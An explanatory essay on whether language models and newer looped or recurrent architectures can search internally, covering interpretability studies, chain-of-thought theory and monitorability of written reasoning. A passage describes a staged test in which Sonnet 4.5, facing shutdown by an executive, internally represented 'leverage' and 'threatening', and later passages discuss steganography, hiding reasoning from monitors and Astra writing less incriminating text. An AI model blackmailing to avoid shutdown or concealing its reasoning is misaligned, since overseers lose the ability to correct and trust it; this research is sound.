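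For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the matching answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 coming to the top in successively later layers.

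Planned rhymes use the same kind of representation. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Sonnet 4.5 ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the representation at every token, the line ended with "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

Several operations can read the same representation. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The paper points out that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit could have changed at most one of those answers. Swaps did not always work. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the answer that matched the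 new concept 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred when the lens had detected the original concept only weakly.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active of these patterns at every token, across a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

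The workspace gives a language model a place to put a goal or an intermediate result where many operations can use it, which is one of the things a general-purpose search would need. But the layers share information, not procedures, so the copying problem remains. The workspace also seems too small to hold many plans at once. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared in it at any one token, and only one or two in any single layer.

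Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he notes that the lens reveals the variables a model stores but not the algorithm that computes them. He also considered a simpler explanation for the two-step results: a general sense of Frenchness might lead to both "France" and "Paris" without one leading to the other. In that case, swapping the intermediate step should work no better than swapping the answer. This was true of some prompts in Qwen, but in Claude, swapping the intermediate step worked earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model computes the answer from the intermediate step.

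### The four questions, applied to language models

The evidence for planning in language models is strongest on whether they can take a new goal. In the rhyme experiments, researchers changed only the target word, and the model usually wrote a line that ended with it. This is a small example of the retargeting that Wentworth's definition requires. But every target was a word to end a line on, and nobody has shown that a single forward pass can take a wide range of goals and produce a plan of several steps for each.

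Researchers have found several candidates active together inside models, but have not shown that the models compare them. The workspace findings are evidence that models reuse representations, which does not establish that they reuse one procedure. Whether any planning ability extends beyond the training data is especially hard to judge, because that data covers so much. The cleanest test so far used invented facts, and the models failed when both facts were new.

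### What the tools could miss

The lack of evidence for general-purpose search inside language models is only weak evidence that it is absent. *Searching for Search* explains that an experiment looking for candidate solutions inside a network can find them only if they are in a form its method can detect. A planner might search through constraints rather than whole plans, just as a traveller, before settling the details, can work out that any long trip will involve booking a flight and getting to the airport. Efficient representations may also be harder to recognise, because compression removes the regularities that distinguish a signal from noise.

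The existing tools could miss some kinds of planning. Anthropic's 2025 method does not explain the model's attention patterns, yet an attention head was an important part of the look-ahead in Leela's chess network. Nainani and colleagues' test is designed to detect plans aimed at a single token. The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to one token. It also shows little in the first third of the layers, either because there is nothing to find or because the lens cannot detect what is there. A search spread over many layers and positions might not depend heavily on any one feature, so suppressing features individually or in small groups could miss it.

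The lens also lists words without showing how they relate to each other. In one staged test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the listed words included "leverage", "threatening" and "solution". The model may have been weighing blackmail against other options, or it may only have recognised what kind of story this was.

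Well-practised skills can bypass the workspace too. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, Sonnet 4.5 named the wrong language but still continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. A search procedure used often enough in training might also run outside the workspace, where the lens would not detect it.

Negative results are more convincing when they concern a specific mechanism. Gemma's "habit" features had no effect until the last word, which is good evidence that Gemma did not use them to plan the rhyme. For general-purpose search, a model's performance is better evidence than a failure to find the mechanism, because performance can be tested whatever form the search takes. If Gemini 3 Pro has a hidden search procedure that works within a single pass, it was not enough to answer most of Greenblatt's three-step questions.

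## Does reasoning written out in text supply the missing search?

Language models rarely have to answer in a single pass, and the leading ones write out long reasoning before they answer. Fiora Sunshine acknowledged in a comment that models run in a loop to generate text, but considered this different from running an optimiser within one pass. Another commenter replied that Sunshine's intuition was right about a single pass but not very relevant to how people use transformers in practice.

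### The loop around the network

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe text generation as a simple recursion. Let $f$ be the network, which takes a text and returns the next token, and let $x$ be the prompt. The text after each step is

$$f^{0}(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^{k}(x)\cdot f\big(f^{k}(x)\big),$$

where the dot means that the new token goes on the end. Every step uses the same $f$, with the same weights. The invented 60-layer transformer from earlier needed 15 copies of its evaluator to run 15 rounds of search in one pass. If it writes down the result of each round and reads it back, one copy is enough for 15 rounds or for 1,000. Search then saves weights whenever $s < T$, as in a looped network, and not only when $ks < T$.

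Writing also weakens Vendrov's objection, which assumed a fixed budget of computation for each decision. A model that can write for as long as a problem requires can run a procedure that needs few weights but a lot of time. In the 10 by 10 maze, breadth-first search makes at most 360 wall checks, or 3,600 tokens at ten tokens per check. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a reasoning model with 14 billion weights wrote more than that, an average of 4,208 tokens per answer, on the difficult mathematics problems chosen for the study.

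The loop carries little information at each step, though. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, and only tokens take a late layer's result back to the first layer. Each round of the search therefore has to fit within one forward pass and end in something the model can write down.

### How much do the extra steps add?

According to Merrill and Sabharwal, whether written reasoning supplies the missing search depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. For an input of 1,000 tokens, logarithmic growth means about ten steps, and they knew of no concrete reasoning problem for which so few would help. Linear growth means about 1,000 steps, enough to simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads each symbol. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers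 can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These include Horn satisfiability, which a transformer probably cannot always solve in a single pass.

The proof makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one step at a time. Each written token records one step, and attention looks back through the tokens to work out what is on the tape. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems a transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written steps on an input of length $n$, then

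$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

So the transformer can do anything a Turing machine does in $t(n)$ steps, but it can't do anything that needs much more than $t(n)$ cells of memory. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps.

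These results apply to slightly idealised transformers. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. Writing out the steps to solve planning and satisfiability problems in their general form could still take impossibly long.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved that if a trained transformer loses the content of its reasoning, it can be no more accurate than the best circuit of fixed depth on the same task. To test this, they trained small transformers to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, with 60 possible results. Transformers that wrote down the running result after each step were always right, even after 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60. Transformers that wrote nothing down could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers,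 about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

The same team replaced the finished reasoning of four open models with filler and made them answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and one model lost 82 points on the harder AIME 2024. These losses may overstate how much the models depend on written reasoning, since the models had little practice at answering after filler. Shuffling the sentences of the finished reasoning barely affected accuracy, but the models had originally written those sentences in order, so this result only shows that a model can find the answer in shuffled text.

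### A puzzle solved in text

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied written search in the number game Countdown. One of their puzzles is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 using arithmetic. The table breaks down an invented but typical solution.

| Written step | Work done within passes | What the text carries forward |
|---|---|---|
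| 30 + 4 = 34 | Choosing a promising pair and adding it | The total |
| That is 2 too many, and 25 and 3 can't make 2 | Comparing 34 with the target and trying to close the gap | The verdict that this attempt fails |
| Go back. 32 is 8 × 4, so make 8 from 25, 30 and 3 | Noticing a useful factor of the target | A new, smaller goal |
| 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8 | Arithmetic | A solution to the smaller problem |

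Four numbers can be combined in three operations in 3,888 ways, counting different orders separately, but this solution pursues only two ideas. Heuristics within the forward passes rule out most of the combinations. The text records the attempts and lets the model abandon one and start another.

Vendrov would probably not call this very search-like. It fits Wentworth's definition much better, particularly in the third step, where the model produces a smaller problem of the same kind and solves it with the same weights. Vendrov found Wentworth's argument from subproblems strong only for recurrent networks, and a transformer that reads its own text behaves like a recurrent network.

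The boundary between work done in the text and work done within forward passes can move during training. One of Gandhi and colleagues' models at first wrote out its checks, for example "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it wrote only one attempt after another until it reached the target. It must still have been checking the attempts within its forward passes.

### Does training teach models to backtrack?

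Developers train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Gandhi and colleagues gave two models with three billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown. Both started out poor at it, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

Qwen already checked its work and backtracked fairly often before this training, while Llama seldom did. When the researchers showed Llama examples of such behaviour before the training, it improved about as much as Qwen. It did equally well when all the examples ended in wrong answers, but examples of meaningless placeholder text did not help. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, so it is unlikely to teach backtracking to a model that never backtracks.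 When the examples included all four behaviours the team studied, training strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened setting subgoals and working backward from the target.

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of why models trained on perfect solutions might not learn to backtrack. In their toy model, a path forks into $W$ branches, each with $K$ stages, and the target lies at the end of one branch. Each stage has $L$ parallel links. When a walker leaving a dead end reaches the end of a stage nearest the fork and chooses at random, it is $L$ times as likely to turn back towards the dead end as to continue out. The shortest routes contain no retreats, so a learner that imitates them never improves at leaving dead ends. Its search time grows in proportion to $WL^K$, compared with $WK$ for a learner rewarded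 for reaching the target quickly. With five branches, ten stages and three links, these are about 295,000 and 50. Imitation also worked once the examples included the rewarded learner's retreats. Both learners are simple tables of probabilities, so this is a possible explanation rather than evidence about language models.

In real models, reinforcement learning may mostly teach when to backtrack. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues used a reasoning model to decide when a step such as checking was due, then steered the activations of the base model it was trained from to produce that step. For reasoning models trained only by reinforcement learning, steering about 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered roughly 76% of their improvement in accuracy over the base model. For those that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning,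 it recovered only 11%. Similarly, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction computed from a base model's activations triggered backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model.

Training does not always make models better at changing strategy. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million pieces of written reasoning on mathematics, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. The models changed strategy in only 6.3% of them. They did not do so more often as training went on, and they were usually less accurate when they did. Models may change strategy mostly on hard problems, though, which would lower accuracy even if the changes helped. The models were also small, and their short training raised the smallest model's mathematics score only from 31% to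 35%.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A model could settle on an answer in its first few passes and then write reasoning that has no effect on it. Bogdan and colleagues tested how much individual sentences in a model's reasoning affect its answer. They had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just after a particular sentence, and another 100 times from just before it, so that it could write a different one. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answers more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. The study covered only ten problems, all of which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and only the reasoning before the model settled on an answer.

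Much of what models write after first reaching an answer has little effect on it. In *First Try Matters* (2025), more than 90% of the reflections that followed a model's first proposed answer confirmed it, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 late steps in 314 answers and found that the model's preferred answer never changed. Real checking also leaves the answer unchanged when it finds no mistake, but across so many steps one would expect it to catch at least a few errors. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues cut the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy by stopping once the model had committed to an answer.

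How much written reasoning contributes to the answer depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On questions that mainly tested recall, the probes could often identify the answer near the start of the reasoning, well before a second model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on, roughly in step with what the text revealed, though the match was looser for GPT-OSS. Backtracking occurred almost entirely in responses where the probes' predictions also changed substantially.

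Written reasoning can also fail to correct a bad first guess. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that full written reasoning often ended in the same wrong answer the model gave without reasoning. Correcting individual steps seems to work better than reviewing a finished answer. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), explicit corrections raised the share of correct steps from 64% to 84%.

On hard problems, models appear to search for solutions in their written reasoning. They mostly pursue one idea, repairing it and occasionally dropping it, and seldom list many candidates and rank them.

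### Could an AI automate research with weak forward passes?

Thane Ruthenis argued in his essay about current AIs that the classic arguments about risk don't describe systems that are unable to plot internally. One commenter, apparently Ryan Greenblatt, objected that such systems could still make human researchers obsolete by doing their goal-directed reasoning in natural language. He estimated about a 15% chance that AI will be able to automate research and development while being unable to do non-trivial goal-directed reasoning in a single pass.

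Ruthenis replied that the idea of an AI that could automate all research but not reason about consequences was incoherent. The commenter mostly agreed, but said he had meant only that a single pass through the network could not reason about consequences, and that the system as a whole would reason very well. Ruthenis accepted that written reasoning might turn language models into agents, but expected it to take so much computation that a better architecture would arrive first. He called this a hunch, based partly on the failures of AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop to pursue goals. The hunch now looks wrong, since models that reason in text were solving open problems in mathematics by 2026.

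Bogdan Ionut Cirstea thought the probability was far above 15%. Developers want architectures they can train in parallel, and Merrill and Sabharwal's work suggests that these will be limited in what they can do in one pass. Written steps make up for this limit, and Cirstea cited theoretical results in which they also make problems easier to learn. He compared an AI that relies on written steps to a person who does all their deliberate thinking as an inner monologue. That person could be an excellent researcher but terrible at scheming without the monologue. He later took OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, as significant evidence for his view. Redwood Research's finding that most progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning is also significant evidence for it.

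Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, agreed that this was important and said visible, faithful reasoning was probably his favourite alignment strategy. But he didn't think developers were on course to achieve it. Training can reward a model for concealing some of its thoughts, and a model might learn steganography, or hiding information in ordinary-looking text. He was hopeful about a test in which a second AI paraphrases the reasoning as the model writes it. If the model then does much worse, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.

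The later experiments support part of each position. The theorem by He and colleagues implies that long serial reasoning has to pass through the text, as Cirstea's argument requires, but it does not require the text to be honest or even readable. Boppana and colleagues found that the text matched the models' beliefs more closely on hard questions, which is encouraging if dangerous planning is also hard. However, they did not test models that had a reason to hide their plans.

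Models are also becoming more capable within a single pass. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is in line with a UK government estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra may repeat some of its layers, so its score is not clear evidence about ordinary transformers.

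Sunshine may therefore still be right that an ordinary transformer has no compact general-purpose search within a single forward pass, but that does not mean a system built on one cannot search. A reasoning model can take a new goal from its prompt, break it into smaller goals and apply the same weights to each. How well it does this depends on the problem and its training.

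## Which newer architectures could search internally?

A transformer can loop by writing out its reasoning as text that people can read. Several newer designs loop through activations instead, so they could in principle store one search procedure and run it for many rounds before producing a word.

### Looped language models

If $x$ is the input to a looped network and $h_t$ stands for its activations after $t$ loops, then

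$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x),$$

where $f$ has the same weights every time. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model of this kind with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers read the text, a block of four layers runs over and over, and two more layers produce the prediction. With 32 loops, the activations go through 132 layers, although the network stores only eight. The block has about 1.5 billion weights, so 32 separate copies would need 48 billion.

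The block receives the input again on every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which must use the data at every step, not just the first. They initialized $h_0$ randomly, which encourages the block to reach the same result from any starting point. They also varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model could work with more or less computation.

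They built the model partly because they hoped that a network with few weights and a lot of computation would learn general strategies instead of memorising. This reasoning resembles the argument from compression. They also hoped the network might explore several directions at once.

After training on 800 billion tokens, the model did better on reasoning tests when it ran more loops. In a review of looped models, Sebastian Raschka notes that its scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on school mathematics and programming improved with more. But extra loops were a poor substitute for writing out the reasoning. According to *Latent Chain-of-Thought*, going from 4 to 32 loops raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems only from 3.11% to 4.93% when the model could not write out its steps. When it could, it scored 24.87% on one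 measure and 38.13% on another.

Later models use fewer loops. ByteDance's Ouro, with 2.6 billion weights, runs 48 layers four times. Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, runs 22 layers twice. Raschka reports that its developers found further loops added little and made training slower and less stable.

Long loops are hard to train partly because of a shortcut that saves memory. Developers often calculate how to adjust the weights from only the last few loops. Geiping and colleagues used the last eight. In *Parcae* (2026), small models whose adjustments were calculated from only the last four loops did worse when trained with many loops than with eight, despite the extra computation.

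Whether looping helps depends on what the comparison holds fixed. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that compared a 12-layer block run twice with an ordinary 24-layer transformer, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for the ordinary one, despite having about half as many weights in its layers. But it was worse at predicting text in general. Raschka describes a separate study in which looping improved multi-step mathematics without increasing how much a network could memorise. Both results fit the idea that shared weights favour procedures over stored facts, although solving a word problem need not involve search.

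Kahn reported that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. That seems too high as a general estimate, because a repeated layer takes as much computation as a new one. SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka also covers, compared looped and ordinary models with the same computation per token, number of weights and memory for previous tokens. Its looped models had up to 54 billion weights and ran the middle half of their layers twice. Looping reduced training computation by an estimated 6.8% to 18%, which is useful to developers but modest.

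### Thoughts that never become text

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe another way to add a loop, in which the network's final activations are fed directly back into its first layer without the model choosing a token. Each such "continuous thought" reuses all of the network's weights and can carry far more information than a token.

Hao and colleagues tested this method, which they called Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They gradually replaced the written steps of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with continuous thoughts. With continuous thoughts, the model solved 34.1% of school mathematics problems, compared with 42.9% when it wrote its reasoning and 16.5% when it answered immediately. On artificial logic puzzles that amount to finding a route through a graph, it solved 97.0% with continuous thoughts and 77.5% with written reasoning.

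Hao and colleagues suggest that this is because one continuous thought can hold several branches of a search. A written token commits the model to one next step, but a list of activations can blend several. If every point in a graph leads to three new ones, there are 81 points four steps from the start, and a written search might have to visit many of them one by one. If each thought could extend every branch at once, four thoughts would reach them all.

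To look for this, the researchers interrupted the model after one or more thoughts and made it continue in words. It gave substantial probability to several next steps early on and to fewer later. A search over several branches would look like this from outside, but a model that was merely unsure of the answer could produce the same pattern.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) provides stronger evidence. It proves that a two-layer transformer can use continuous thoughts to extend all the branches together, and reports that a small trained model came to represent them this way. Models seem to need training to do this, though. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that language models not trained to use blends of tokens mostly followed the strongest token in the blend.

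At each step, the full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, receives both the token it has just written and the final activations that led to it. Raschka reports that a version with one billion weights wrote shorter reasoning on competition mathematics without losing accuracy, but that the shortening disappeared after training to follow instructions. The readable text from such a model may contain only part of its reasoning.

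### Small recursive puzzle solvers

Two tiny networks attracted attention in 2025 because they solved puzzles that much larger language models had failed to solve. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million weights. It runs two modules repeatedly, updating one more often than the other. Its developers reported 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

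The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured a score of 32% on its own hidden puzzles. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points, so the two-module design contributed little. Much more of the score came from an outer loop in which the model repeatedly revised its whole answer, and especially from using this loop during training.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model dropped the hierarchy and did better. It has two layers and seven million weights. It holds a current answer $y$ and a set of working activations $z$, and alternates between two updates:

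$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z), \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z).$$

It normally updates $z$ several times before revising the answer $y$, then starts again from the revised answer. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87% on a set of very hard sudokus.

A network that revises its answer many times could be searching, but it could equally be steadily improving one solution. *Open Problems*, a page from an unsigned online book, cites a 2026 analysis by Efstathiou and Balwani that supports the search interpretation. They examined the working activations and described the process as "adaptive search on an attractor landscape", meaning that the network moves among several stable states instead of just settling into the nearest one.

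Even if they are right, these networks are far from general-purpose search. Each type of puzzle needs its own trained network. For ARC-AGI, training also includes the example grids from the test puzzles, and the network learns a separate label for each puzzle, so it cannot start work on an unfamiliar one.

### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba read text in order and update a fixed-size state at every token. They are recurrent, so it is natural to expect them to escape the transformer's depth limit. Many of them do not, because their updates are too simple. The basic form is

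$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the current token's input and the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ do not depend on the state. Substituting one step into the next gives

$$h_{t+1} = A_{t+1}A_t\,h_{t-1} + \big(A_{t+1}B_t x_t + B_{t+1}x_{t+1}\big).$$

Two merged steps have the same form as a single step, so a computer can merge the steps in pairs, as it can when adding a long list of numbers. A million tokens take 20 rounds of merging, so a network with 60 such layers needs about 1,200 rounds rather than a million.

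This shortcut speeds up training but limits what the models can compute. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that Mamba and similar designs can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the same class that limits transformers. Under the usual conjectures, they cannot reliably track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps either.

Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear operation to the state at every step, so the steps can't be merged. This gives them real serial depth, but they have to process tokens one after another. Some designs are in between, such as Gated DeltaNets, which the Chinese model Kimi-K3 uses in some of its layers. They have more complicated matrices $A_t$ and can track some things that Mamba cannot. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that Kimi-K3 has much more serial depth per layer than standard transformers,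 and they find this somewhat concerning.

### Planners over world models

In all of these designs, training would have to discover a search procedure. Designers can also build one in, as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to pursue this programme.

At its centre is a world model $M$, a network that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a certain action. A cost function $C$ measures how bad a situation is. From a starting situation $s_0$, the system looks for the actions that minimise

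$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_t = M(s_{t-1}, a_t).$$

The search uses the same world model, $M$, for every step of every plan it considers, and carries the predicted situation forward from each step to the next. Changing $C$ changes the goal, and $M$ does not need retraining. For situations that $M$ can predict, this is close to what Wentworth means by general-purpose search.

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) is a small working example. Its world model learned from about 62 hours of video of robot arms. Given a photograph of the desired result, a program samples many possible actions, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and then samples more actions near those whose predicted results best match the photograph. The system moved objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, but took about 16 seconds to choose each action.

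DeepMind's MuZero had already combined tree search with a learned model, and mastered Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. Games suit this method because a fairly small model can predict them almost perfectly. In settings that are harder to predict, a thorough search tends to find plans that score well only because of errors in the world model. So these systems search by design, but they can plan well only in settings their world model predicts accurately.

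### How much computation can go unwritten?

The designs differ enormously in how much serial computation they allow between readable steps. Take a network with 100 layers and a task that takes 10,000 tokens or continuous thoughts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, together with Sheffield and colleagues' rules for loops and continuous thoughts, gives roughly these limits:

| Design | Longest unwritten path | In this example |
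|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | Layers | 100 layers |
| Looped transformer with four loops | Layers × loops | 400 layers |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | Layers + tokens | 10,100 steps |
| Continuous thought | Layers × thoughts | 1,000,000 layers |

The recurrent network's path is much shorter than the one for continuous thought because its state can move to the next token or up to the next layer, but never back to a lower layer. A continuous thought starts again at the bottom layer and can go through the whole network each time.

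For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ activations per token and a text of $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximate depth in individual operations as

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

Geiping and colleagues' model has 5,280 activations per token and was trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so each layer adds about 81 operations. Its depth is about 10,700 operations with 32 loops and would be about 21,000 with 64. The deepest open models that reason in text reach at most 17,000. A developer can therefore deepen a looped model without adding weights, though a looped model is not necessarily deeper than an ordinary one.

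Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure so developers can calculate it before training. A step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material people understand, and nobody has since added new kinds of output or trained the model to use the existing ones as a code for something else. Text that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable. Developers can therefore use the measure to establish that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but not that anyone will understand those tokens.

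Counting loops can also understate the depth. To save memory, a looped model might share stored activations between loops, so that early loops read what later loops computed for previous tokens. Unwritten reasoning could then continue from one token to the next, however few loops each token gets. Nanbeige's developers tried this sharing, but the model did worse, so they released a version that keeps each loop's activations separate.

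### What the leading models use

The claim that Astra loops comes from The Information, a technology publication, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the model learned to reason but does not mention its architecture. Raschka thinks the claim is very likely true, but notes that Jakub Pachocki's statement about depth would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

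Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. They don't know the depth of any closed model, but would be surprised if one were more than twice as deep as the deepest open models. If none is that deep, no leading model does anything like long chains of continuous thought.

Astra's behaviour has changed in ways that more unwritten computation could explain. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that it seems to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating, but found no evidence of messages hidden in the text. None of this establishes that looping is the cause. Raschka points out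 that more capable models often need fewer written steps because they make fewer mistakes.

### Will developers adopt recurrence?

A transformer can train on every token of a document at once, because the document already contains the right next tokens. Looping over the layers mostly preserves this advantage, since all the tokens can go through each loop together. Continuous thought and nonlinear recurrence lose it, because each step needs the activations from the previous step.

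Passing activations forward adds much less delay during reinforcement learning than during text prediction, because the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time whatever its architecture. Suppose a developer spends 90 days training a model to predict text and 10 days on reinforcement learning, and that recurrence would make the prediction stage five times slower without affecting the rest. The total would rise from 100 days to 460. If the split were 10 and 90 days, it would rise only to 140. Developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning than they did a few years ago, so the relative slowdown from recurrence is shrinking. They could also train an ordinary transformer on text and add the recurrent connection afterwards.

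Looped models have other attractions. They do more computation with each weight, so chips spend less time exchanging data, as Geiping and colleagues point out. Kahn adds that competitors would find it harder to train their own models on reasoning that never appears as text.

Safety is a reason to hold back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to prefer architectures that need written text for serial reasoning, other things being equal, until other ways of inspecting models are as good as reading that text. That condition rarely holds when a rival's model is cheaper or better. Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, other companies might, and urged him to lead work on a common standard.

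Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish the serial depth of their most capable models, including those they use only internally, and to have outsiders verify the figures. People could then see a shift towards recurrence even if companies kept most details of their designs secret.

### Have looped networks learned general-purpose search?

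Nobody has shown that a looped language model contains general-purpose search. Higher scores with more loops are weak evidence of search, because a network can use extra loops to look up another fact or refine an estimate. Geiping and colleagues found that their model's activations sometimes moved in circles while it worked on numbers. This suggests that the model repeats a computation, but not that it compares plans.

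Theory shows only that looped transformers have the capacity for search. Le and colleagues discuss a proof that a looped transformer can reproduce $m$ steps of written reasoning in $m$ loops. The construction does not rely on the loops alone, since it also needs $m$ extra token positions and a wider network. The proof also does not show that training would find the necessary weights.

The clearest cases of learned procedures in recurrent networks are still narrow ones, such as the Sokoban agent's planning and Kohli and colleagues' network that follows long chains of facts. Neither network took on a new kind of goal. A direct test would be to give a looped language model goals unlike those in its training, prevent it from writing anything down, and measure whether its plans improve with more loops. In the closest experiment so far, on school mathematics, extra loops barely helped, but it tested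 problem-solving rather than new goals.

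## Why do some researchers expect catastrophe from architectures not yet built?

Nobody has found general-purpose search inside a trained network, but some researchers expect AI companies to keep changing their designs until it appears, with catastrophic results. The AI safety researchers Thane Ruthenis and Steven Byrnes have both made this case at length. Ruthenis argues that today's language models are safe only because of what they cannot do. Byrnes predicts that a learning algorithm like the brain's will replace them.

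### One limit on ability and danger

Ruthenis's 2023 essay about current AIs comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The classic arguments about catastrophe concern agents that privately search for ways to reach their goals.
2. Language models do not do this, and making them larger will not change that.
3. The same lack limits both what language models can achieve and how dangerous they can be.
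4. AI companies want to remove the limit on ability, and sooner or later they will.

Therefore, the companies will eventually build systems to which the classic arguments fully apply.

The idea of a private planner comes from people, who can plot and deceive. More intelligent people are generally better at it, and groups with only slightly different values have often fought bitterly. Ruthenis worries about a system that could out-plan everyone as easily as the cleverest people out-plan others. Some researchers reply that language models contain no such planner, which they liken to a homunculus, a little person inside the machine. Ruthenis agrees. He thought companies could make language models a thousand times larger without accidentally causing human extinction, although people might still misuse them. But he concludes that language models lack something essential to general intelligence,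 not that general intelligence is safe.

The argument depends most on its third premise, that ability and danger share one limit. Models that write out their reasoning have gone well beyond what Ruthenis expected of language models. If the premise is true, the danger should have grown too, without any new network design. Ruthenis left room for this when he wrote that a language model inside suitable software might no longer count as a mere language model. But in that case his argument gives no reason to think the danger requires a new architecture.

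### The small change

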